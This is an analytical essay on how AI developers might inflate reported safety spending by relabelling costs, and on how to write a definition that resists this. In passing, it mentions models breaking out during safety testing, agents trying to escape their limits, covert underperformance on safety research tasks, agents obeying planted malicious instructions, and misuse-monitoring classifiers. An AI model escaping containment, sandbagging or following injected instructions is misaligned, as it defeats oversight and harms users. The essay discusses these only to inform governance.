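A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $200 million on work whose only purpose is safety, such as checking whether a model deceives its testers. Its safety share is therefore 2 per cent. The developer then widens its definition of safety step by step, reclassifying costs that were already part of the $10 billion. Finally, it narrows what it counts in the total.

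| Step | Safety spending ($ million) | Stated total ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole-purpose safety work only | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| Add 600 of preference training | 800 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Add 250 of security | 1,050 | 10,000 | 10.5% |
| Add 150 of capability evaluations | 1,200 | 10,000 | 12% |
| Add 300 of shared infrastructure | 1,500 | 10,000 | 15% |
| Drop 4,000 of pre-training from the total | 1,500 | 6,000 | 25% |

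The developer now reports a share more than twelve times as large, although it still spends every dollar on the same thing as before. A reader could undo the steps if the developer published each of these amounts, as investors could with Cisco's inventory charge, but not from the 25 per cent alone.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses 25 per cent as an example of a minimum share for safety research. The pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants developers to commit to that share before their models score 205 on an index of AI capability. Both proposals mean a share of compute, not a share of research spending with the largest item left out, but someone who saw only the headline figure might miss the difference.

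ptd chose 25 per cent partly by analogy with nuclear plants, where safety often takes at least 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. It is fairly easy to say what a reactor's containment building is for, but much harder with dual-purpose work on AI.

### Preference training, security and evaluations

In preference training, a form of post-training, people or another AI model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains its model to give answers like the preferred ones. One answer may be preferred because it refuses to explain how to make a poison, and another because it fixes a programming error in fewer lines. A developer can reasonably argue that both comparisons help align the model, since alignment means making it do what people want. Safety researchers also helped develop the technique. But the developer would have done most of this training anyway, to have a product it could sell.

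The developer could split the cost instead of counting all of it. If a tenth of the comparisons concerned harmful requests, the developer could count $60 million of the $600 million, and its share after this step would be 2.6 per cent instead of 8. The split would be a rough estimate, because the model learns from all the comparisons together.

Security spending partly protects a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of model weights among its measures for blocking harm from the company's own models, so there is a reasonable case for counting security as safety. However, stolen weights would also save a competitor an enormous amount of research, so any company would pay to protect them for commercial reasons. The invented developer counts all $250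 million of its security spending as safety, including the cost of its office door locks.

Developers also need to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If evaluators use too little compute, they may wrongly conclude that it couldn't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that evaluators can use compute on one long attempt at a task, which lets the model explore and correct its mistakes, or on several shorter attempts, which make it more likely that one succeeds.

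A careful evaluation can therefore be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapidly rising compute costs were putting financial pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, so evaluators may also have to spend more on containment.

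But product engineers use many of the same tests and can train the next model on the successful attempts. The hypothetical developer counts all $150 million as safety spending because any of the tests might reveal a danger.

### Filters on a product

Developers use AI models to scan customers' conversations for misuse, which can take a lot of compute. Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent compute overhead. If that overhead applied to everything a developer ran, monitoring would take about a sixth of its total compute. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative company, misuse classifiers take 4 per cent of all compute.

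Filters reduce risk, but a developer also has commercial reasons to run them, because misuse can damage its reputation and drive away business customers. The cost of filters rises with sales, so a developer that doubles its customer base may double its spending on filters without learning anything new about making models safe.

It can also be hard to say how much a filter costs. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude check its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

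The safety check takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation to answer the customer. If the answer takes 100 units of compute and the check adds 1, an accountant could charge only that 1 unit to safety. But the check also depends on some of the other 100, so the accountant could instead split the total evenly between the two uses and charge 50.5 units to safety. Both methods have some logic, but the second gives a figure about fifty times as large.

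Developers also monitor their own AI agents. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's systems blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, about 50 of which went to human reviewers. Such monitoring may catch an agent that is trying to escape its limits, but it may also catch one that is about to delete a colleague's files, which any employer would pay to prevent.

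The invented developer leaves filters out of its safety share because it records them as a cost of serving customers, not as research. If it added $500 million of filter costs to its safety spending after the evaluations step, its share would rise from 12 to 17 per cent. That calculation would add the filters only to the numerator. Adding them to the denominator as well would give 16.2 per cent.

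### Shared infrastructure and job titles

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its registration statement, which Gan quotes. It can move capacity between customers, research and its own staff, so no chip is dedicated to safety. The networks, data storage and software that connect the chips are shared in the same way. Safety researchers use all of these, so a developer can fairly count part of their cost as safety spending, but the size of that part depends on what other work the developer has classified as safety.

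The invented developer spends $2 billion of its $10 billion on shared infrastructure, and divides this in proportion to how it classifies the other $8 billion. It has already counted $1.2 billion of that $8 billion, or 15 per cent, as safety, so it also charges 15 per cent of the infrastructure, or $300 million, to safety. If it had counted only its $200 million of sole-purpose safety work, the same rule would have added $50 million, and safety would have been 2.5 per cent of its total spending.

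So $250 million of this addition comes from the earlier steps, and an auditor who checked only how the developer divided the infrastructure would find nothing wrong. The $300 million raises the safety figure by a quarter, which is less than the 33 to 50 per cent by which US federal examiners had seen indirect costs inflate health insurers' quality spending.

Giving employees a safety title has little effect by itself. Retitling a hundred engineers who cost $500,000 each would add $50 million, or half a percentage point of a $10 billion budget, and would add nothing to a share measured in compute. The effect could be much larger if the developer classified compute by the department that used it. If a team that selects pre-training data moved into the safety department, all the compute for its experiments would then count as safety compute. Dean and Larsen would avoid this by having people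 and AI models classify each workload separately, but classifying by department is much less work.

A developer may have a good reason to move engineers to safety work, since safety experiments also need people who can write fast training code. Outsiders already disagree about whether such jobs count as safety work. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at AI developers under AI safety when some looked like lobbying or engineering support. 80,000 Hours chose that category for its own job board, so the listings aren't evidence that the developers mislabelled anyone.

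### A narrower denominator

The last step in the example removes $4 billion from the total and leaves safety spending unchanged. The developer argues that a pre-training run is more like building a factory than doing research. It could also point out that safety research has no equivalent of such a run, so including it makes any safety programme look small. The change raises safety's share from 15 to 25 per cent. Without the earlier steps, it would have raised the share from 2 to 3.3 per cent.

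A developer can use ordinary arguments to measure safety work against a smaller total, which makes its share look larger. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, research that does little to advance capabilities takes 4 per cent of all compute but about 6 per cent of research compute, which excludes idle chips and the compute used to serve customers and run filters. In Gan's model, safety starts with 5 per cent of all compute, which is 9 per cent of the compute that does not serve customers.

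A developer can raise its safety share only so far by leaving the cost of serving customers out of total spending. Gan calculates from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went on something other than paying customers, so leaving them out would raise its safety share by at most 37 per cent of its previous value. By contrast, the invented developer's share grew by two-thirds when it left out pre-training.

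### Whether safety and capability work can be separated

Some researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argues that many safety properties are so closely connected with capability that a company could train a larger model and advertise it as progress on safety. The paper's evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, not from budgets. But if a model's safety score rises whenever its developer makes it larger, the developer can cite that score to justify counting ordinary training as safety spending.

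Ren and colleagues point to methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable, and they did not conclude that all safety progress is capability progress. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, so a developer could misjudge its own work in good faith.

Other researchers doubt that alignment work can be clearly separated from capability work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a fund for alignment research, calls the two "not canonically distinguishable". Its example is interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. A researcher who discovers why a model makes false statements may also have discovered how to make it more useful. Still, the fund would pay only for projects with a weak enough measured connection to capability, so the proposal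 depends on telling some projects apart.

AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two, partly because companies know more about their own work than the regulator does. When it modelled a 25 per cent minimum for safety, it assumed that this work would advance capability as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on capability research. On that assumption, safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount of capability compute. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it probably varies a lot between projects. Westover and Sheffield likewise think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track exactly which work improves capabilities.

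*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also found that capability and safety improvements appear to be only partially correlated. How often an agent uses its tools correctly is largely separate from how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in its input. Safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. This counts against the view that capability and safety are inseparable, at least for agents, but it doesn't settle how an accountant should classify a training run that improves both.

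A task's description also doesn't establish whether the work is safety or capability research, because similar work can carry either label. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), for example, OpenAI framed matched coding tasks as either safety or capabilities research.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. People who defend counting preference training usually mean that it makes models safer, while those who object usually want to know what a developer does for safety beyond what it would do for profit. Both can be right about the invented developer's $600 million, which may have made its model much safer, although a rival that cared nothing about safety might have spent almost as much.

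A figure meant to show extra effort should therefore leave out most preference training. The drawback is that if customers like a safety method, its developer will soon have a commercial reason to pay for it, and the work will stop counting. A figure meant to cover everything that reduces risk avoids this problem, but it could include a large part of ordinary engineering. The invented developer reaches 15 per cent by reporting this broader figure to people who want to know about extra effort.

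### What each route would leave behind

Each of the seven routes would change something besides the safety share, but often only inside the company.

| Route | What would change | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Reported post-training costs fall by as much as safety spending rises | Finance staff, and readers if the developer reports both |
| Security | The same suppliers' bills appear under a safety code | Finance staff and auditors |
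| Capability evaluations | Supposed safety tests supply product claims or training data | Anyone who reads the product claims; auditors with workload logs |
| Filters on a product | Safety spending follows customer traffic | Readers, if the developer reports both often enough |
| Shared infrastructure | Safety costs rise after the developer changes how it divides shared costs | Auditors who can see the calculation |
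| Staff titles | Safety headcount jumps without new hires, and another team shrinks | Employees, and outsiders who follow job titles |
| Narrower denominator | The definition of research changes, or the total no longer matches the accounts | Anyone who compares the published documents |

All of these changes can have innocent causes. Safety spending can jump without new hires if a team receives a month of compute for one large experiment. A share that covers a single week, like Anthropic's, might change a lot because of one such experiment. A matching fall in another category is better evidence that costs were reclassified, but the new category could be the right one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged about Chinese companies' research records.

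Most of these traces also depend on a change from one report to the next. A developer that used the broad definition from the beginning would show no jump, no matching fall and no new wording. Auditors have the same difficulty with a company that has always hidden its advertising costs in another account. Developers have published so few safety figures that there are usually no earlier ones to compare with a first report.

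Outsiders can measure how much compute a developer uses more easily than they can establish why. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Cloud providers can also see whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. This would be little help with the invented developer, because preference training and pre-training are both training, and a safety evaluation involves running a model just as answering a customer does.

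Evidence of a project's purpose is mostly in the developer's own records, which can be detailed. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, messages and other documents and organised them into 542 groups at several levels to estimate how much of its research AI carries out. A similar exercise could show what people on a "safety" project did.

Dean and Larsen want developers to log every workload. For research, the log would include the owner, the code and the data. For models running inside the company, a category in which they include evaluations, it would also record whether the output is used in training. An auditor could then identify evaluations that had produced training data.

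They argue that stronger audits could limit error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether capability research uses most of a company's compute, as it does in their example. But if the error is 6 per cent of all compute, it is larger than the 4 per cent that their example company uses for other research.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measurements such as Anthropic's compute allocation, so they might notice when a project changed category. Employees might notice sooner, but DXC's assistant controller noticed doubtful costs and questioned them quarter after quarter, and the company kept excluding them.

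### Too few developers for a regression

McVay found signs of shifting across thousands of companies but could not identify it in any one of them. That approach can't be used here because there are too few companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the largest developers of advanced AI, of which there are five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

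McVay's prediction model had seven weights to estimate for each industry and year, including the constant. With only five developers, countless combinations of weights would fit the data exactly, leaving no unexplained part in which to look for relabelling. Adding more years would help only if the weights stayed about the same, and AI developers' spending has changed too quickly for that. Annual figures from one company are also not independent evidence, because the company may have used the same doubtful definition every year.

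With only a few developers to compare, even a good prediction model could not detect modest relabelling. Suppose honest safety shares typically differed from the prediction by 5 percentage points in either direction. An average over 5,000 developers would have a margin of error of about 0.14 points, small enough to detect an average inflation of one point. An average over five developers would have a margin of about 4.5 points, which is too large to detect it.

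The invented developer added 13 points before it changed the denominator, which might stand out even among five developers, but only if the others define safety more narrowly. If all five counted preference training as safety, the increase would not register as unexpected in the model.

McVay could also compare two published lines, because companies that moved costs out of core expenses reported larger special items. A developer that publishes only a safety share provides just one number. Checking whether the costs return to their old category the next year wouldn't help either, since a developer can keep calling them safety.

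Outside estimates are more useful for checking the denominator. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five developers uses for research and development and how much for running models. If a developer's stated research total were 40 per cent below such an estimate, someone could ask whether the developer had left out pre-training. The estimate could not show how much of the remaining research was for safety.

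With so few developers, examining their projects one by one makes more sense. Dean and Larsen suggest that each developer publish descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects that it has not classified as capability work, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If the invented developer sampled 30 projects from its $1.2 billion of directly charged safety spending, weighting them by cost instead of compute, about 25 would be preference training, security or capability evaluations. Even if only a tenth of the spending were misclassified, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. The reader would still have to recognise it, and a developer could accurately describe the same training run as either "aligning the model with human preferences" or "making the assistant more helpful".

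## What kind of definition resists relabelling

If two accurate descriptions of a training run put it in different categories, the developer's definition of safety work has to determine which category applies. The cases from company accounts, tax relief and health insurance support seven rules for writing such a definition, though the evidence is much stronger for some rules than for others.

| Rule | Main evidence | Strength of support |
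|---|---|---|
| Write down a test with explicit exclusions | Health insurers' exclusions; DXC's missing policy | Moderate. Examiners could easily remove excluded costs, but nobody measured how much relabelling the exclusions prevented |
| Count direct costs only | Health insurers' overheads | Moderate for the problem, weak for the remedy, because the savings are only a forecast |
| Record the reason when approving the work | DXC's data centre | Weak to moderate. The case is detailed, but it is one company |
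| Fix the total and tie it to audited accounts | DXC's reconciliation; OpenAI's compute pledge | Weak. The reconciliation showed how much DXC excluded, but didn't stop it |
| Restate earlier years when the definition changes | DXC's broader wording of 2020 | Weak. The case shows the need for the rule, not that it works |
| Have competent outsiders check projects at random | British tax relief | Strong for measuring errors, moderate for reducing them |
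| Be careful with thresholds | Chinese tax relief; health insurers | Strong. Companies changed what they reported to reach them |

Britain also offers some evidence of what happens when a rule is loosened. International accounting standards regulated non-recurring items less than the British rules they replaced. Under the old rules, researchers had found only weak evidence that companies misclassified recurring costs. After the change, managers were more likely to use their discretion over non-recurring items, according to *Managing earnings using classification shifting: UK evidence*. This is consistent with the American case, in which detectable shifting fell when regulators narrowed the definition of discontinued operations. But other accounting rules changed at the same time in both countries, so neither case isolates the effect of the wording.

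A good definition does little to prevent relabelling if nobody checks how companies apply it. British tax law defines research in detail, but HMRC greatly underestimated the errors in claims until its officers audited some at random. If an AI developer published an excellent definition but kept its projects secret, outsiders could likewise miss errors in how it classified them.

Precise rules also encourage companies to rearrange their spending. Suppose a definition counts only direct costs, so a developer can't count part of its own network as safety spending. The developer could instead rent chips for its safety team from a cloud company whose hourly price includes a network, and count that shared cost as part of a genuine invoice. American health regulators deal with this by counting only an outside supplier's direct costs. A safety definition could do the same, though a cloud company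 may not want to reveal its costs.

### Whether more detailed accounts reduce shifting

Requiring companies to publish more lines may make it harder for them to misclassify costs. In American evidence, companies with more detailed income statements appear to shift less, as do those whose lines match the ones their industry peers report. More detail helped less where the audit was complex, and did little to reduce shifting into discontinued operations.

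Dridi (2025) found the reverse among listed British companies. Those with more comparable accounts did more classification shifting and relied less on discretionary accruals. A plausible explanation is that comparable accounts make odd accruals easier to notice, so managers turn to a method that leaves net income alone. The British and American results may not conflict, because they use different measures of comparability. Dridi measured whether companies turn similar economic events into similar earnings, while the American measure is based on whether they report the same lines.

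*Expense shifting and revenue shifting in the income statement* (Bansal, 2024) found that companies treat moving expenses and moving revenue as substitutes. Similarly, a developer that could no longer raise its safety share by enlarging the safety category would probably look for ways to shrink the total instead. The study also associated international accounting standards with less shifting, unlike the British evidence. The effect of new rules may depend on how strict the old ones were.

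There is also a theoretical argument for publishing fewer lines. In *A Theory of Classification Shifting*, managers must report some items as core and others as non-core, but can choose how to label the rest. They label good news as core and bad news as non-core. Investors can't ignore the labels, because some are accurate. A manager who reports one combined figure gives up the chance to shift items, and can stand apart from managers who classify strategically by doing so. A developer that published only its total research spending would likewise have nothing to relabel, but the total wouldn't show how much it spends on safety.

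The best argument for more detail is that it gives readers something to check a figure against. An American rule, described in EY's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* (2025), requires public companies to break down certain expense lines by kind of cost, such as employee pay and depreciation, in fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2026. This breakdown wouldn't show how much research spending went on safety. But if a developer also published the pay of its safety staff, readers could compare it with total pay in the research line, and ask questions if safety pay had doubled while the total hadn't changed.

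### What IFRS 18 will require

A new international accounting standard, IFRS 18, brings some company-defined figures into the accounts. It takes effect for reporting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies must also apply it to the earlier periods they show for comparison, according to EY's *Applying IFRS* (2024).

The standard covers what it calls management-defined performance measures. BDO's *IFRS 18 requires detailed disclosure about management-defined performance measures* describes these as subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its accounts to convey management's view of its financial performance. Adjusted operating profit is a typical example. For each measure, a company must put the following in a single note, as listed by the accountancy firm RSM UK:

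- what aspect of performance the measure represents, and why management thinks it useful
- how the company calculates it
- a reconciliation to the closest subtotal under the international standards, with the line of the income statement that each adjustment comes from
- the effect of each adjustment on tax and on the share of profit belonging to minority owners
- how the company worked out each adjustment and its tax effect

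A company that changes a measure must explain the change and give its reasons. It must also restate the comparative figures or disclose that restating them is impracticable. According to BDO's *IFRS 18*, a change in the method of calculation doesn't count as a change of accounting policy, so the stricter disclosure rules for accounting policies don't apply. A company can still redefine its measure, but readers will normally see the earlier figures calculated the new way.

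These requirements would have helped with a case like DXC's. The audit opinion covers the notes, so an auditor would have had to examine the merger costs as part of the accounts. DXC would also have had to restate earlier figures when it broadened its description in 2020. However, IFRS 18 doesn't apply to DXC, OpenAI or Anthropic, because they all report under American rules.

The standard wouldn't cover a safety share anyway. It applies to subtotals of income and expenses, which are amounts of money calculated on the way from sales to profit, such as earnings before interest. A safety share is a ratio, safety spending divided by research spending, and it doesn't measure financial performance. The standard is useful to someone drafting a safety definition mainly as a tested list of headings, though accountants have yet to see whether it changes companies' behaviour.

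### A model definition

The test of whether a developer would pay for a project without the safety goal misclassifies some projects that are approved only because they both reduce risk and improve the product. The developer would not fund such a project without the safety benefit, so it would count as sole-purpose even if half of its value was commercial.

A second test, whether the developer would fund the work if it brought no product benefit, closes the gap. To see how the tests combine, suppose a project costs $30 million and the developer can put a value on each kind of benefit.

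| Value of the lower risk ($ million) | Value to the product ($ million) | Funded with no product benefit? | Funded with no safety goal? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | Yes | No | Sole-purpose |
| 20 | 20 | No | No | Dual-purpose |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes | Dual-purpose |
| 5 | 40 | No | Yes | Dual-purpose |

Sole-purpose work can therefore have some commercial value, if the developer would have paid for it anyway. No developer could fill in the first two columns accurately, but the people who approve a project usually know whether anyone on the product team asked for it.

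A model definition could use the two tests to divide all research spending into three columns:

| | Sole-purpose | Dual-purpose | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The developer would fund it with no product benefit, and would not fund it without the safety goal | It reduces a risk that the developer named in advance, but fails the sole-purpose test | Everything else |
| Example | Checking whether a model deceives its testers | Preference training | Pre-training |
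| Costs included | Direct costs | Direct costs | All remaining research costs, including shared infrastructure |
| If in doubt | Move it to dual-purpose | Move it to other | Leave it here |

Direct costs would be the computing time a project used, pay for the hours staff recorded on it, and an outside supplier's own direct costs. The definition would exclude executives' and lawyers' pay, lobbying, publicity and ordinary office security from both safety columns, whatever reason the developer gave.

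Before a project started, its approver would record which risk it addressed, who had asked for it and how a product team might use the results. A project without this record would go under "other". If a project's results later helped to train or run a product, examiners would presume it was dual-purpose unless the developer showed otherwise. The American rule for health insurers similarly excludes doubtful activities by default.

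The total would be all research and development spending in the audited accounts. A developer that changed the definition would recalculate the figures for earlier years and publish both versions for the year of the change. Outside examiners would choose projects at random from each column, including "other". By checking "other" for misplaced safety projects, they could tell whether a developer's errors were careless or all went in one direction.

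A share measured in compute needs additional rules because developers use several generations of chips and must convert them to a common unit. Suppose safety researchers use 300 old chips while everyone else uses 700 new ones. If one new chip counts as two old ones, safety's share is 17.6 per cent. If it counts as three, the share is 12.5 per cent. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish these conversion ratios with every report.

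Examiners would also have to confirm that they had seen all the compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides verification into two tasks: checking that the compute auditors can see matches the reported allocation, and checking that no other compute is hidden from them. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, is mainly concerned that a company might use hidden compute to break limits on AI development, but hiding capability work would also inflate the reported safety share.

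### The invented developer's new report

Under the model definition, the invented developer that raised its safety share from 2 to 25 per cent would report this:

| Column | Spending ($ million) | Share of research |
|---|---|---|
| Sole-purpose | 200 | 2% |
| Dual-purpose | 1,000 | 10% |
| Other | 8,800 | 88% |
| Total, as in the audited accounts | 10,000 | 100% |

The dual-purpose column contains $600 million of preference training, $250 million of security and $150 million of capability evaluations. Examiners would probably exclude the office door locks, which would barely change the total. The developer would give its safety share as "2 to 12 per cent". The lower figure covers what it spends for the sake of safety, and the higher one is a generous upper limit on spending that reduces risk. The lower figure is the better measure of extra effort, and the midpoint is not an estimate of anything.

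The $2 billion of shared infrastructure stays under "other", although safety researchers use some of it. Excluding it from the total as well would give 2.5 to 15 per cent, which is arguably fairer. But the developer would then have to decide what counted as infrastructure, which would create a new way to change the result. Excluding the $4 billion pre-training run instead would raise the range more, to between 3.3 and 20 per cent. The model definition allows neither exclusion, because the total has to match the accounts.

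Even an accurate share can't show where additional safety money came from. If the developer moved $500 million from capability research to sole-purpose safety work, that column would rise to 7 per cent. If the money came from serving customers instead, total research would also grow, so the column would rise to 6.7 per cent. The figures are nearly the same, but only the first change reduces capability work. In Gan's model, taking the compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if the developer does the safety work early, so the second change may be worth making too. A reader interested in the pace of AI development would need the dollar amounts as well as the percentages.

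Westover and Sheffield, like Dean and Larsen, are interested in that pace, so they classify work by its effect rather than the developer's reasons. The advantage is that an expert can judge the effect without knowing why anyone approved the project. But an effect may appear years later, and a safety team's past work would be reclassified if it led to an accidental discovery. Westover and Sheffield accept such errors because they would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. They also think it matters little how a definition classifies work that uses hardly any compute. Their approach seems better for a limit on capability research. In a report on safety effort, it would miss important research that uses little compute, so the definition also needs to consider the reasons behind a project.

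### Objections to the funding test

The definition's most serious weakness is that nobody can observe what a developer would have funded if the product benefit had not existed.

But documents can help, as the landlord's plans did with DXC's data centre, and examiners can often find similar evidence about a research project. They could check whether the product team had requested the work, whether its results went into a model on sale, whether the developer kept paying for it after the product team lost interest, and whether competitors that show little concern for safety do the same work. This evidence doesn't prove what the developer would have done, but it can contradict a weak claim. Under the rule for doubtful cases, an examiner who can't decide puts the project in the dual-purpose column, so the lower figure would be too low more often than too high.

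Managers could also learn which reasons are accepted and write those. If a form asks which risk a project addresses, a team that wants a faster coding assistant can write that bugs are a security risk. If DXC had required managers to record reasons, they might have written "integration" thousands of times.

A written reason is most useful when examiners can compare it with something written for another purpose. A manager asking for $50 million has to persuade whoever controls the budget, and may promise more sales in that request while calling the same project safety work on the form. A false entry is also riskier for the manager than a blank one, because it can be evidence of intent. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their figures where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial disclosures. Those consequences wouldn't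 deter a manager who sincerely believes that every improvement makes a model safer, so examiners also need to understand the work.

A third objection is that the definition undercounts safety that developers build into their products. Training a model not to help with poisons may protect more people than a separate research project, yet it could be counted in the dual-purpose column because customers also prefer a well-behaved model. A developer's lower figure might even fall because its safety work succeeded. Suppose it spends $50 million a year on a method for detecting false statements, and customers start to want it. Under the definition, that spending would move to the dual-purpose column, and the lower figure would fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent.

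The upper figure would stay at 12 per cent, so the work would still be counted. The developer could also list such transfers separately to show readers that it hadn't cut anything. It shouldn't restate earlier years in this case, because the project's purpose changed, not the definition. This solves the accounting problem, but journalists and regulators may still quote only the 2 per cent, and a developer that takes safety seriously in its products would have a fair complaint.

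The definition could also lead developers to favour work that counts as safety spending. They might prefer separate safety projects to safer products, just as an American health insurer below its minimum has less reason to pay for fraud prevention. A developer could also raise the lower figure by running a huge, unnecessary experiment. No spending definition solves this well, because spending measures effort and not results. Publishing the dual-purpose column reduces the temptation somewhat. So does publishing descriptions of randomly chosen projects, because experts could identify experiments that weren't needed.

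Developers would be more tempted to relabel work if regulators set a minimum for the lower figure. With a minimum of 5 per cent, the invented developer would need another $300 million of sole-purpose work, and it could get all of it by reclassifying half of its preference training. Companies' responses to the Chinese tax threshold suggest that a company in this position would probably combine some real work with some relabelling. A reward in proportion to spending isn't obviously better, because in Chen and colleagues' simulations it cost more than the threshold when enforcement was weak. Regulators would be sensible to collect a few years of figures before setting any minimum, so that examiners have earlier reports to compare with. The drawback is that safety research might be most useful during those years.

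### The correlation test of 2024

One alternative to judging a developer's reasons is to measure whether its safety results are separate from capability. *Safetywashing* tried this in 2024 for benchmarks. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with one row for each model and one column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of weights on the 12 tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Each model i received a single score:

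Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models, so models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others. The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to compare how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical and around zero if they are unrelated. They repeated the comparison using training compute instead of the score for the 21 of the 26 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

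Two benchmarks measured alignment by how much people, or a model imitating their judgement, liked the answers:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. By this standard, MT-Bench measured general capability about as well as the tests designed to measure it. The result supports putting preference training in the dual-purpose column, since it aims to produce answers that people prefer.

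This support is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers compared finished models rather than projects, and a company that can afford more training compute can also afford more preference training, so some of the correlation may reflect the developer's wealth. Twenty-six models is also a small sample. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would be consistent with a true value from about zero to nearly 70 per cent, so the boundary between high and low is very uncertain.

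A developer could also exploit the test. A benchmark that scored models at random would have almost no correlation with capability, but it wouldn't measure safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation isn't evidence of a good benchmark. An auditor could reasonably use a high correlation to challenge a claim that work is sole-purpose, but shouldn't accept the claim on the basis of a low correlation alone.

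Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. The alignment research fund proposed in 2026 would use a similar test to choose projects, but the main compute-reporting proposals of November 2026 classify each workload directly, without using benchmark correlations.

The 2024 results also describe models that are now far behind the best ones, and current models do so well on several of the 12 tests that those tests no longer distinguish between them. Repeating the exercise would require a new capability measure, and developers disagree about which to use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer replied that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement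 learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully (Kaplan, 2026). If an auditor used pretraining loss as the capability score, a project that made a model much better at coding through reinforcement learning could look unrelated to capability.

### Letting a model classify the work

Examiners would struggle to read the records of every project at a large developer, but an AI model could. Anthropic did something similar for its September 2026 measurements, although it was measuring how much research AI was doing, not what the research was for. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's model Claude examined how staff carried out tasks sampled from the company's records and how far AI was involved. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (work that AI does entirely by itself).

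According to the ratings, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it reached AL5. The exercise suggests that a developer could also have a model sort hundreds of kinds of work into sole-purpose, dual-purpose and other, and repeat this every few months with the same instructions. Renaming a project wouldn't necessarily change its category, because the model could read the code and messages as well as the title.

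The result would depend heavily on what the developer chose to count. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic estimated AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research compute in one week in July, less than half the share of work that Claude led in August. The months differ and the definitions may too, but compute use also varies widely between tasks. A task that takes a researcher a week can use hardly any compute, while one training run can use a great deal. Sole-purpose safety projects could likewise make up 10 per cent of a developer's tasks but 2 per cent of its spending. The model definition avoids this choice by requiring a share of spending that matches the accounts.

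The larger problem is that Anthropic was assessing itself. It chose the records, wrote the instructions and used its own model at both stages. Using a second Claude model as the rater guards against some random mistakes, but the two models may share blind spots. A model's classification also depends on the documents it is given. If DXC's staff had given a model the approval code for the data centre move but not the lease, it would probably also have classified the move as integration.

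Outsiders could test such a classifier fairly easily by removing the stated reason from a sample of projects, or replacing "aligning the model with human preferences" with "making the assistant more helpful", and seeing whether the ratings changed. If the ratings changed, the model was rating the description and not the work. Examiners could also classify a random sample themselves and publish how often they disagreed with the model, as Dean and Larsen suggest auditors do with estimates of error. The sample should include both high-confidence and low-confidence ratings, since a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

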